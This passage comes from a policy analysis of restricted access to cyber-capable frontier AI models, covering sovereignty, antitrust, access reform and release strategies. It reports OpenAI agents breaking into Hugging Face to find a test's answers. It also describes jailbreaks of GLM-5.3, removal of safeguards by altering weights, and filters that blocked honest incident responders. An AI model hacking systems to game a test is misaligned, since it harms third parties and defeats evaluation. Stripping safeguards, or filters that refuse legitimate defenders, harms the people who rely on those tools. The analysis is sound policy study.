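In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey examine the June shutdown as a warning to other countries. They point out that businesses in allied countries lost the models mid-task, without notice and usually without any remedy under their contracts. Buying through a large cloud company gave no protection, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and all its distributors lost the models at once. France's president warned that European governments could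 not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Two American think tanks expected customers to leave. CEPA, which studies European policy, wrote that European and Asian buyers were looking for less erratic suppliers. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* named Chinese models as the likely alternative. Both claims are mostly predictions. The shutdown proved that a government can withdraw a model within hours, but the immediate damage was limited because customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. It was therefore only a mild test of the effects of such a withdrawal.

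The restrictions on Mythos lasted longer. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to a letter from Henry de Zoete, the AI Security Institute's director, to a British parliamentary committee. The institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release but could not test this one. It did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in advance.

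Later that month, CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported the request to withhold new models. The stated reason was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Once a model is on general sale, the institute can test it as any customer could. But to measure a model's full ability, the institute needs a version with the filters off, which only the developer can provide. The independent results that supported Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview in April depended on cooperation that the US government can now delay.

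### What a dependent country can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and describe all other countries as dependent to some degree. The two producer states control about 90% of the computing power for the most advanced AI. Woodward and Rogoyski rule out training a competitive model for nearly all other countries. They cite estimates that the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion for the largest models by 2027.

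Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper over time because better algorithms halve the computing needed about every eight months. A model that takes $1 billion of computing to train today would take about $125 million two years later, even if chips did not improve. A determined country can therefore follow the leaders, but its defenders would be using older models than some attackers have.

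Woodward and Rogoyski recommend buying narrower kinds of control. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| What a country buys | Cost | Protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic servers running downloadable or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government cutting off a model | The available models trail the best ones |
| Legal control over data and the right to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data | Adds no ability |
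| Existing models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign suppliers | Little use against advanced attackers |
| Staff and facilities for testing models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge what a model can do | Early tests need the developer's cooperation |

The first option depends heavily on how good the downloadable models are. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, is one of the strongest. In joint tests, the British institute and CAISI had it attempt the same kind of 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models, with their filters off, averaged 28.5 steps and finished six or seven times in ten. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had averaged 16 steps, so on this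 test the downloadable model was roughly five months behind.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. On 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that this kind of fallback suits routine work such as sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches are urgent.

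Running such a model also takes many specialised chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64. Renting 64 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at the summer's contract price of $3.96 per chip per hour would cost about $2.2 million a year. A government could easily afford that, though one set would serve only a limited number of people at a time. A country that rented the chips from an American cloud company would still depend on the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models and China could stop publishing new ones.

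They suggest that businesses use two suppliers, preferably one from each producer state, keep a downloadable model as a fallback and, where possible, get contracts that guarantee notice before a withdrawal. Customers with a second supplier and a fallback model would barely have noticed the June shutdown. The contracts would have helped less, since Anthropic had no notice to pass on.

Governments can also bargain for assurances, such as published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation and exemptions for allies. But Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that promises alone would satisfy anyone, and compare the problem to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, and Russia and China developed their own systems, at a combined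 cost of tens of billions of dollars.

The June controls lasted less than three weeks and may have been an exception, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse tools that have worked once. The reported request over British testers, a month after their August paper, supports them, although it delayed access without cutting it off. They admit that they are generalising from one case, and they warn against spending on AI at the expense of ordinary security. Most successful break-ins still exploit unpatched software and weak passwords, so fixing these would almost certainly protect a poor country more than having its own model.

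The US government takes similar precautions. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, a week before the directive to Anthropic, it told its national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

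## Who should decide, and what those left out lose

By autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were choosing who could use their least restricted models, and the US government was helping to review some of the applicants. No legislature had given either of them that job. Toh and Jain consider whether it should go to the developer, a regulator, or an independent body that would certify each model and set the terms of access.

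### Three possible holders of the authority

A developer knows its model better than anyone else. It has tested the model for months, can see suspicious use, and can cut off a customer within minutes. It can also act quickly. Anthropic named its partners the day it announced Mythos Preview, while the US government took until August to finish a voluntary framework for reviewing such models.

But the developer profits from its choices. Amazon and Google, two of Glasswing's launch partners, have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. They may have been the right choices anyway because their software reaches so many people, but Anthropic was not a neutral judge. Developers also see only part of the threat. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the government has classified intelligence about attackers and knows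 which systems its own agencies depend on.

Competition between developers limits the harm of restricted access only if their criteria differ, so that a customer refused by one company can be accepted by another. Defenders of the developers can point to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released within weeks of Mythos Preview and which scored close to it on hacking benchmarks. But a lone researcher who writes exploits is shut out of the relevant tier at both companies.

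A government can claim a mandate from voters, and it can pay to protect organisations that no company would choose as customers. Its claim to decide is strongest where an attack on one organisation would harm many others. But such harm crosses borders. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said the spillovers were too big for "a single sort of national approach", according to GARP (2026), an association of risk professionals.

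Governments can also reward friends and punish critics. The June export directive applied to a company already in a legal fight with the Defense Department. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* warns that officials who can delay a release could use the delay to change how a model describes contested subjects. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the worry applies less to approving individual customers. But outsiders would struggle to detect either kind of abuse while the government keeps its criteria secret.

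Legislation could reduce that danger. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence institute RUSI, contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act. Two published articles of the Act let EU officials demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, whereas the American threshold for review is classified. The European rules are only a partial precedent, because they cover inspecting a model but not choosing its customers.

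An independent body would not have to protect sales or win elections. Toh and Jain prefer this option, with national AI safety institutes working inside each country and a standards body working across borders. They would model the standards body on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical rules.

Such a body would have no built-in way to enforce its standards. Companies follow internet standards because equipment that ignores them may not connect to everyone else's, but a developer that ignored an access standard would lose nothing unless a law or its customers punished it. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced testers, is part of a government and still needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release. Hurel adds that specialists still disagree about how much access an outside tester needs, and that the EU's code of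 practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it.

Hurel responds to the complaint that standards take too long by saying that developers and governments could agree now on a common vocabulary, basic disclosures and published criteria, and leave formal standards until later. This would address the delay but not the lack of legal power.

Toh and Jain note that the arrangements can be combined. The most workable combination would probably have legislators set the duties, developers decide on each applicant, and an outside body hear complaints and check the records. Developers would still make the urgent decisions, but they would no longer be the only judges of whether those decisions were fair.

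### The argument from fairness

The case against the present arrangement can be set out in five steps:

1. Access to the best model gives an organisation a large advantage.
2. Developers publish only some of the criteria by which they choose customers.
3. Applicants whom they refuse have no appeal.
4. Anyone who distributes a large advantage in this way owes the people left out reasons that they can examine.
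5. Developers should therefore give public reasons for their choices.

The first premise is only partly established. Firms with early access published about twice as many flaws as they otherwise would have, but Mosk found no clear fall in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. The second and third premises are largely true of both companies, although Anthropic publishes detailed requirements and lets applicants reapply after a week.

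The moral argument depends on the fourth premise, which many people would reject in ordinary business. A wholesaler doesn't have to explain why it turned a shop away. Anthropic's position is different because it justified the restriction as protecting the public and chose new members partly by how many people an attack on them could harm. When a company excludes people for the public's benefit, the public can reasonably ask it to show that the exclusion works.

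Two weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos, some banks without access were asking whether JPMorganChase had received an advantage, according to *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026). By then, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had confirmed that they had the model too. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have it "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). But Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said it was right to limit access for the time being.

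A small bank might gain little from using the model itself. Dortch (2026), in *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide*, notes that community banks lack the developers and software teams of large ones. They depend more on outside vendors, according to ProSight's *A Call to Action With Mythos in View*, so they often won't have the code that the model would search. Cost and a lack of processing power, which ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* cites as further barriers, don't seem decisive. The model runs on Anthropic's or a cloud partner's servers, and at the April list price, a 100-million-token run with 98% input would have cost about $2,700 even with no discount for cached text, far less than the staff who can check and act on the results.

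The fairness argument therefore applies best to a medium-sized bank that writes its own software and competes with JPMorganChase for the same clients. A small bank's complaint is that it needs its software suppliers to have access but may not know whether they do, because Anthropic did not name most of the organisations it admitted in April. The large banks have at least been sharing data on their findings.

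Bank supervisors were left out as well. In April the Federal Reserve and the Treasury summoned the heads of the largest US banks to warn them about Mythos Preview. The Fed then had no access to the model for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

The tiers for writing exploits admit only organisations, so an independent security researcher who proves flaws for a living would have to join or start a firm to use them. The measured loss to outside specialists since April is small, but it excludes work they never attempted because a filter would have refused it.

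The companies could defend this rule openly, since one person can't easily provide the managed devices and supervision that they expect from a firm. The third premise is weak, because a researcher with ten years of published discoveries has nobody to persuade that this record is as good as a company registration. Hurel reports that even some researchers who have been given access don't understand what kind of access it is or how far they may go in testing a model.

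**A hospital system outside the United States** may be refused access because of where it is. In September no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1. A foreign hospital can't vote for the government that influences the decision, so its own government has to bargain for it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that by June the EU had said Anthropic offered it Mythos access after talks, and that OpenAI had decided to admit the European Commission. Giving officials in Brussels access doesn't directly give it to hospitals, and most countries have less to bargain with than the EU.

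The hospital has the strongest claim to an explanation and an appeal, but it would probably struggle to use the model. Hospitals run all day, so installing every patch would disrupt care, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that many need help deciding which flaws matter and what to do when they can't patch. ARPA-H, an American research agency, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and fix flaws in hospital equipment, and one of its teams is building a simulated hospital network for testing. A foreign hospital would benefit much more from finished tools like these than from access to the model.

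### Who should go first

The usual reply to the fairness argument is that a scarce defensive tool should go first where it protects the most people. For example, repairing a browser protects the small banks, researchers and hospitals that use it, whereas giving one hospital a model protects only that hospital. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes two ways to rank defenders. One ranks them by reach, starting with the cloud companies and security providers that already serve many customers, and the other by consequences, starting with the power, water, transport and communication systems whose failure would do the most damage.

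That is a good reason for admitting some organisations before others, but it doesn't justify keeping the order secret. Transplant services publish how they rank patients, even though donor organs are far scarcer.

Ranking organisations by how many people they serve can also put them in the wrong order, because well-defended organisations may gain less from the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early access cuts a cloud provider's yearly risk of a serious breach from 1.0% to 0.9%, and that the provider serves 100 million people. The expected number of people spared a breach is 100,000. If access and practical help cut the risk at a group of water utilities serving one million people from 20% to 5%, the expected number is 150,000, so the utilities should get access first.

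Anthropic said in May that computing power was not limiting access. The stronger constraint is the danger of leaks. If each member carries a 1% yearly risk of a leak, as guessed earlier, admitting 1,000 more organisations would add about ten expected leaks a year. That is a reason to keep the number of direct users small, but not to make everyone else wait, since a few vetted firms could use the model on behalf of hundreds of clients.

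Giving the first group priority is also justified only while others are on their way to being protected. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gives time for vaccination but cures nobody. They warn that China's long period of tight controls ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people had been effectively vaccinated. In June they wrote that downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by about eight months, so the last defenders to get access might have little time before attackers can download similar models.

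### The worry about concentrated power

Someone still controls access even when the queue for it is perfectly fair. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* of a "permissioned frontier", in which a few companies decide who may do advanced research and which lines of work are acceptable. Konwinski accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". Konwinski's example is the hidden limit that Anthropic put on Fable 5's help to rival developers, and Konwinski faults the company for thinking the decision was its to make.

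Konwinski bases the alternative on the history of the internet. Large telephone and computing companies had strong reasons to build closed networks, but a few engineers kept the basic protocols open, and others built industries on them without asking permission. Konwinski also argues that openness improves safety, citing medicine and aviation, which became safer when many people could find and correct mistakes.

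Defenders of restriction have a good answer to the comparison: an AI model could help someone break into a hospital's computer systems, and an internet protocol can't. They can also point out that the frontier is less closed than Konwinski feared in June, since both companies now sell their newest general models to anyone. Toh and Jain concede that restriction concentrates ability in fewer hands. They would reduce this concentration by giving researchers and auditors structured access to the strongest models, but they don't claim that this would eliminate it.

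This reply is stronger for customers than for researchers. Buying a model's answers is enough for most businesses, but a scientist who wants to study how the model works needs its weights. General sale also continues only as long as both the developers and the government allow it.

Konwinski proposes a research commons with its own large computing resources, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. Its budget would not match those of the largest developers, but it could pursue methods that they overlook. If it built a model as good at hacking as Mythos, however, it too would have to choose who could use it, and Konwinski doesn't explain how.

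Hurel worries about governments and sees access to AI being "securitised". Security scholars use this term for recasting an issue as a threat so serious that it justifies exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers. Hurel expects companies to lose independence as a result. Each developer negotiates with Washington alone, and giving the government early access can bring the developer contracts and protection from rivals, so one that refuses could lose both. A shared public standard would give all developers something to cite when officials ask for more.

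Some secrecy is legitimate, because publishing the exact threshold or the full list of those with access could help attackers. Hurel accepts that some of this belongs to national security. The demand is only that outsiders know what triggers a review and what makes a partner "trusted", even if individual results stay classified.

### What competition law can do

No competition authority appears to have examined selective access to a model. In the closest case, the European Commission charged Meta in February 2026 with shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, according to Mint's *EU warns Meta WhatsApp policy could cause serious harm*. In April the Commission said it intended to order Meta to readmit them on the old terms, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Konkurrenceretlig nyhedsoversigt nr 111* (2026). That dispute is about AI developers' access to users, not access to a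 model.

Other inquiries are less directly related to access. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes American investigations of the chip designer Arm and of Nvidia's planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face. The Nvidia investigation could matter to excluded customers, because Hugging Face distributes many of the downloadable models they would use instead. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but over possible risks to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

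American law generally lets sellers choose their customers. Hovenkamp explains in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* that a company acting alone may generally refuse to deal even with its rivals. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, makes an exception when a dominant company uses the refusal to monopolise a market.

An excluded company might argue that the model is an "essential facility". The law firm Farella Braun + Martel gives the four parts of the usual test: a monopolist controls the facility, a competitor can't duplicate it, the monopolist denies access, and it could feasibly provide access. The quick arrival of GPT-5.5 undermines the first two parts, and Anthropic would argue under the fourth that wider access was unsafe. The test also concerns competitors, and a community bank doesn't compete with Anthropic. The US Supreme Court views such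 claims "with great skepticism", according to the Network Law Review.

Madhavi Singh argues in the University of Chicago's ProMarket that Project Glasswing might breach Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between companies. Its members share technical information and best practices, and outsiders get neither these nor the model. Google could secure its browser while some of its competitors waited, and the project included the security company CrowdStrike but not smaller security firms. Singh thinks this could amount to illegal information sharing or a joint refusal to deal.

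The second charge depends on who chose the members. If Anthropic alone picked them, each contract looks like an ordinary seller's choice of customer, and Singh cites no agreement among the partners to keep others out. The charge has also weakened since October, when Anthropic opened its programme to applications. The risk from information sharing remains, because firms that meet to discuss vulnerabilities could drift into discussing products or prices.

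Singh proposes that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued such letters to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate. A letter on Glasswing could have limited what members shared, how long they kept exclusive access and whether they could use the model to improve their own products. It would have made a later prosecution less likely but would not have ruled one out.

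Officials may be less willing to grant larger requests. When AI companies sought a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown in development, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### Proposals for reform

Differential access means shaping access to AI models so that defenders gain more than attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon helped to name the strategy in a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. As first proposed, developers would promote weak models to everyone, manage access to stronger ones, and by default deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few defenders. Glasswing resembles the strictest of these three levels.

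Ee and Kraprayoon now argue that access is only the first step, and that governments should also pay to turn models into tools for particular users, such as water utilities, and send engineers to install them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate agreements for its agencies and for infrastructure operators. These would cover cheap models as well as the best ones, since Mythos cost about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. The proposal would help the small bank and the hospital more than access alone would. But it would give the US government more influence over access, and foreign hospitals would depend on whether it includes allies, as Ee and Kraprayoon recommend.

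Toh and Jain's proposal, MAIAM, would change who writes the rules. Regulating bodies would sort models into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. They would score each model on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and proven safety. The model's tier is the highest that any of the four scores indicates:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage/safety)

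A model that scores 3 for capability and 1 for everything else therefore belongs in tier 3, which is open only to vetted organisations and purposes. Good filters can't lower its tier. If applied strictly, the rule would end public access to Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which anyone can now buy. Decisions would become more accountable, but many more people would be left out. Toh and Jain admit that some developers in some countries would publish their weights regardless.

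*AI Neutrality* (2026), a competition-policy proposal from Vanderbilt University, would forbid model providers to discriminate between the businesses that build on their models. Its main example is Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf. Providers could still vet applicants for security if they gave everyone the same test, but they would find it harder to refuse a company for being a rival.

Smaller procedural reforms could start without a new regulator. The table shows what each would do for the three applicants.

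| Reform | Small bank | Independent researcher | Hospital outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Learns why a rival came first | Changes little, as most rules are public | Learns whether its country is the obstacle |
| Time limits on exclusivity | Knows when the developer must reconsider | Knows when a locked tier may open | Helps only if governments accept the limit too |
| Appeals | Can correct a mistaken refusal | Can offer other evidence of skill and honesty | Can't overturn an export rule |
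| Outside audit | Shows whether investors and big customers got in more easily | Shows how often individuals succeed | Shows acceptance rates by country |

A time limit on restricted access should probably require a new decision rather than an automatic release. After 90 days, for example, the developer would have to end the restriction or publish its reasons for keeping it. This rule suits cybersecurity better than biology, where the developer might give the same reasons at every review.

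Published criteria and appeals carry some risk, because an impostor could learn from a detailed refusal which document to forge next. Developers could limit this risk by telling applicants only whether they failed on identity, security controls, past work or location. Honest applicants would still know whether it was worth trying again.

An outside auditor could examine access decisions that the public can't see. It would need the records of everyone who applied, including those refused, and would have to compare similar applicants. If a developer admitted 80 of 100 large firms and 40 of 100 small ones, the gap might reflect favouritism or the small firms' weaker security. The auditor could distinguish these explanations only by checking whether small firms were refused more often than large firms with equally good security.

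## Restricted, staged, safeguarded and open releases compared

An auditor can check whether a developer chose its customers fairly, but whether the developer should have restricted the model at all depends on what would have happened under another form of release. The table compares four forms on six questions. Staged release here means giving a hosted model first to a small group and then to everyone, without extra filters, which distinguishes it from safeguarded release.

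| Question | Restricted | Staged | Safeguarded general | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse prevented | Most, until a leak or an equal model elsewhere | Most, until general sale | Most of the blocked kinds, while the filters hold | Very little |
| Defenders served | Approved ones, in full | Approved ones first, then all | All, except where filters block their work | All who can run the model |
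| Outside scrutiny | Testers the developer admits | Admitted testers, then any customer | Any customer, but only of the filtered version | Anyone, including study of the weights |
| Developer's revenue | Small | Full, but late | Nearly full | Small, because others can sell the same model |
| Reversibility | Developer can end access | Developer can stop or go back | Developer can tighten the filters or withdraw the model | None |
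| Dependence on the seller | Complete | Complete | Complete | Little after the download, for users with the hardware |

Few people would dispute the reversibility row. The rows on misuse and defenders are harder to fill in, because a restriction works only as long as attackers can't get something comparable elsewhere.

### How long a head start lasts

The head start can end in four ways. The developer puts the model on general sale, a rival sells an equal model, someone publishes an open-weight equal, or access leaks. If each T is the number of days from the first approved access to one of these events, the head start H is the shortest of the four:

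H = min(T_own, T_rival, T_open, T_leak)

For Mythos Preview, counting from the announcement on 7 April, the terms are:

| Term | Event | Days | What attackers could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| T_leak | Members of a private forum got in on 7 April | 0 | The full model, but only a handful of people had it |
| T_rival | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April | 23 at most | A near-equal with filters |
| T_own | Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on 9 June | 63 | An equal with filters |
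| T_open | The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August | About 143 | A near-equal that anyone can run and alter |

Taken literally, the formula gives Mythos Preview no head start, because of the leak. That is too strict, since the forum's members apparently attacked nobody. An event should count only if it gives the ability to people likely to use it for attacks. Stolen weights would count, as would a stolen login that criminals passed around.

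By the same test, it is unclear whether the 63 days measure the defenders' head start. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block hacking requests. If the filters held, the public got everything except the hacking ability, so defenders kept their lead after 9 June and the 63 days measure only how long Anthropic kept its best model off the market. If the filters failed, the lead ended on 9 June or earlier. The same question applies to GPT-5.5, which also refused to write exploits for ordinary users.

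OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol lasted 13 days. So did Google's preview of Gemini 4 Argon, which went to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Thirteen days is too short for much repair work, since even after April the Glasswing firms took a median of 22 days just to go from reserving an identifier for a flaw to publishing it. These previews are probably better understood as a last round of testing with real customers.

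### Three months or six

If filters hold and nothing serious leaks, the head start lasts until an equally capable open-weight model is released. Two recent estimates of how long that takes differ by a factor of two, mainly because they measure different abilities.

The shorter one comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took the best open model's score on an index of general ability and counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had gone on sale 93 days earlier.

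The longer lag, six to seven months, comes from an index that Epoch AI builds only from cybersecurity tests. Barry reported it on 16 October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, where the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart give scores of 157 for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

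The cybersecurity figure matters more here, since the purpose of the head start is to repair software. Raschka's method also leaves out restricted models, so it would start counting too late for Mythos Preview, which never went on general sale. Open models are not always further behind on hacking than they are overall. In July the US testing centre CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model released in June, equal to a December model overall and to a February model on cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

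The size of the gap also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day afterwards because no better open model appeared. Epoch AI's estimate likewise runs to mid-October, but attackers could download GLM-5.3 well before that. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and published the weights about two weeks later, less than five months after Mythos Preview.

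Whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview depends on the test. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared how well the two models write exploits and concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the open. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, on flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind in October. T_open for Mythos Preview is therefore about 143 days for browser exploits and more than 190 days for cybersecurity as a whole.

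### Filters in place of a customer list

Fable 5 is the best test of whether a developer can release a powerful model without limiting it to selected customers. Its classifiers send requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that performance in the rest was practically the same as that of Mythos 5.

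That average doesn't show which users are interrupted. If security teams and biologists account for 2% of sessions, the filters could interrupt every one of those sessions and the overall rate would still be below 5%. A safeguarded release is nearly the same as an unrestricted one for a novelist or an accountant, but a penetration tester gets the previous model.

Anthropic made the filters broad on purpose. It had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its newest models had become good at real laboratory problems. In one test, they were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's shell. Gene therapy depends on that skill, but the same skill could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and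 chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and promised to narrow the filters later.

The evidence that the filters work is good but incomplete. With blocking on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, but nobody tried to evade the filters in those runs. Outside testers who did try found no universal jailbreak before launch, though AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic had promised to reduce false alarms, but its first large change to the filters, a classifier added to block the Amazon technique, increased them.

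Anthropic disclosed one safeguard, a limit on Fable 5's help with AI development, in a 319-page system card but did not tell users when it applied. After researchers objected, the company made the limit visible on 10 June, the day after launch. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes its apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff". API customers now also receive a reason for each refusal.

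Anthropic kept the limit itself, citing national security and its ban on using Claude to build competing systems. It did not want rival countries to use the model to optimise their own chips. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued for the opposite rule. He wrote that if the aim is to keep AI from speeding up its own development, the company with the best model should agree not to use it for that purpose and let everyone else do so. That would slow the leader without holding back those behind it, but it depends on the leader giving up its advantage.

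The secrecy was the worse fault because it undermined the outside scrutiny that general release is supposed to allow. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on AI development under the original policy would have measured a weakened model and published the result as Fable 5's. A silent limit on security work would be more dangerous, because an engineer who got a weak review might conclude that the code was sound. A visible fallback withholds the same help without misleading users.

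### When the filters stop the defender

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI was running with the agents' safeguards switched off, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. Its staff first sent the log to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

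The episode is strong evidence that filters can fail honest defenders when they most need help. Vetting defenders in advance could solve part of the problem. Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers incident response, but it aims to decide on applications within two days, and this intrusion lasted about four. A company that applied only after finding the intruder could easily be approved too late.

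Vetting would not have solved the other problem, that the log referred to stolen credentials. With a hosted model, Hugging Face would have had to send that material to a supplier in the middle of a break-in. GLM-5.2 ran locally, so none of it left the company. GLM-5.2 was also months behind the best closed models, but that hardly mattered for reading logs. Such a lag is a much greater disadvantage when defenders are searching for new flaws.

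Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own servers before an attack, but wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

On 27 July the chip maker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance and argued that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Members of the alliance and other companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter asking American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that his company had never advocated banning open models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. But he rejected the claim that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that it is at least as likely to help attackers more where they have a strong natural advantage, and that developers should test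 each model rigorously before release to determine which side would benefit more.

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. An attacker has little use for a model that is good at reading logs, so the Hugging Face case supports Nvidia's position on log analysis. Writing exploits favors the attacker more, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to fix every flaw on every system. The case provides little evidence about whether an open model that excels at writing exploits would do more good than harm.

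### What the developer gives up for good

A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse requests but can't make the refusals last. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In simulated tests of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's filtered models. They also weakened the refusals by altering the weights, and the model kept most of its ordinary abilities.

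Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI found much the same with other open models, and its evaluations of them were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". People who lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards can use versions that others have already altered. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

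Z.ai tried to reduce the risk by staging the release. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing with vetted security partners, then published them under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. This gave the partners a head start about as long as the 13-day GPT-5.6 preview. After that preview, OpenAI could still have changed its filters or withdrawn the model, but Z.ai could not undo its release.

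The permanence of an open release makes it dangerous to the public, but it also protects individual users from the seller and the seller's government. AISI lists permanence among the benefits of open weights because providers cannot change or retire a model that someone else has downloaded. In June, a government order cut off Anthropic's customers from Fable 5 for 19 days, but no order could have taken GLM-5.2 off Hugging Face's own servers in July.

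Open weights have a clear advantage for scrutiny, but it comes late. Researchers can study how the model works inside, which no API allows, and some of AISI's own safety research depends on this. But if they find a serious fault after publication, the developer can only warn people and release a better version. Outsiders see less of a hosted model, but their findings can lead to changes for every customer at once, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5.

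### Money and hardware

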